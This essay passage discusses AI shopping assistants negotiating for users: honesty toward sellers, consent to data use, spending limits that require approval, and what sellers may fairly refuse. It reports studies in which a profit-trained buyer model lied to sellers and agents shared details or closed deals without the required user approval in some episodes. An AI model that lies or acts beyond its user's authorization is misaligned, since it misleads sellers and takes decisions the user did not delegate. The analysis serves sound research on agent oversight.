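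The duty not to lie to the seller is more contested, since a lie might save the buyer money. An assistant can decline to discuss the budget, or say that it would like to pay 340. If it says that the buyer can't go above 360 when the limit is 400, it is lying. In the grocery experiment, untrained models that knew the other side's limit mostly made misleading statements that were technically true, and these gained them nothing. That changed when the researchers trained a buyer's model for profit. It got lower prices and became less honest. In one test, it lost nearly all of its advantage when the researchers removed the messages and left only the bids. Companies competing to offer the best bargainer could easily end up training models that lie.

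An assistant that lies to sellers wrongs them, and the user has other reasons to object. Sellers who expect lies will stop believing true statements, including those about a real offer from another shop, which is the most useful thing an honest assistant can bring to a negotiation.

### Whether an assistant can consent for its user

A person can authorize someone else to accept a price, so letting an assistant buy a laptop within a price limit raises little difficulty. But a buyer who tells an assistant to "get me the best deal" has not authorized it to agree to the collection of data, to what a seller infers from that data, or to the use of those inferences in pricing.

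Assistants could nevertheless fix one of the worst problems with consent, which is that few people have time to read every pricing notice. An assistant can read them all, and the user could give it standing instructions such as "my supermarket may use my grocery purchases to offer me discounts, and nobody may use anything about my health". That is specific about the seller, the data and the purpose, and the user can change it at any time. It works as consent only if the user understood the instruction when giving it, and if the assistant asks the user about anything the instruction doesn't cover.

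Liu's tests used a structure that would suit this. The client sets one limit up to which the agent may act alone and a higher one it may never cross, and the agent must ask about anything in between. For the laptop, the assistant might buy freely up to 350 dollars, ask between 350 and 400, and refuse above that. The buyer could set the same kinds of limits for data.

An assistant that asks its user to approve every step is safe but pointless, since the user hasn't delegated anything. But an assistant that never asks can buy things the user doesn't need, as when an agent in Project Deal bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned.

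Current models don't reliably check with users when they're supposed to. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, agents gave out a detail that the user had asked to be consulted about in 22 percent of episodes. In Liu's tests, models agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 percent of negotiations. Ordinary program code can enforce some of these limits more dependably than instructions can. When Liu added a check that blocked binding steps without approval, nearly all the unauthorized agreements disappeared. The check didn't prevent disclosures, because it didn't read the messages. A company that wants its assistant to consent on users' behalf could add a similar check on the decision to share data, but it would still need a filter on what the assistant writes.

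Even a perfectly obedient assistant can consent only for its own user. If thousands of assistants accept discounts in return for data, shoppers who refuse may pay more, as the film buyers did.

### What sellers may fairly refuse

A seller doesn't have to haggle. A shop that charges everyone the same price can refuse to bargain with an assistant and still treat the buyer fairly. Sellers can also limit how many quotes an assistant requests, since answering thousands of them costs money, and turn away assistants that lie.

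Sellers need to know that the buyer has authorized the payment. Bansal and colleagues mention a payment protocol from Google, developed with more than 60 organizations, in which the assistant carries a cryptographically signed "mandate". Such a mandate has to prove that the buyer agreed to pay 350 dollars, but it doesn't have to reveal that the buyer would have agreed to 400. A faithful assistant would refuse to show a mandate that revealed the higher price.

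Sellers sometimes have good reason to ask an assistant about its user. A shop that gives new customers 10 dollars off can refuse the discount to an assistant that won't show whether its user has bought there before, because one buyer could otherwise claim it every week. A car insurer can insist on a driving record, since the cost of insuring the driver depends on it.

A shop has a much weaker case for refusing to quote its ordinary price to an assistant that keeps its user anonymous, because it can sell a laptop for 350 dollars without knowing who the buyer is. If the shop quotes 350 dollars to buyers who identify themselves and 380 to those who don't, it is charging 30 dollars for privacy, as the supermarket did when it raised its shelf price for shoppers who stayed out of its loyalty scheme. If every shop in town does the same, the assistant can find the lowest price on offer, but it can't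 get the 350-dollar price without identifying its user.
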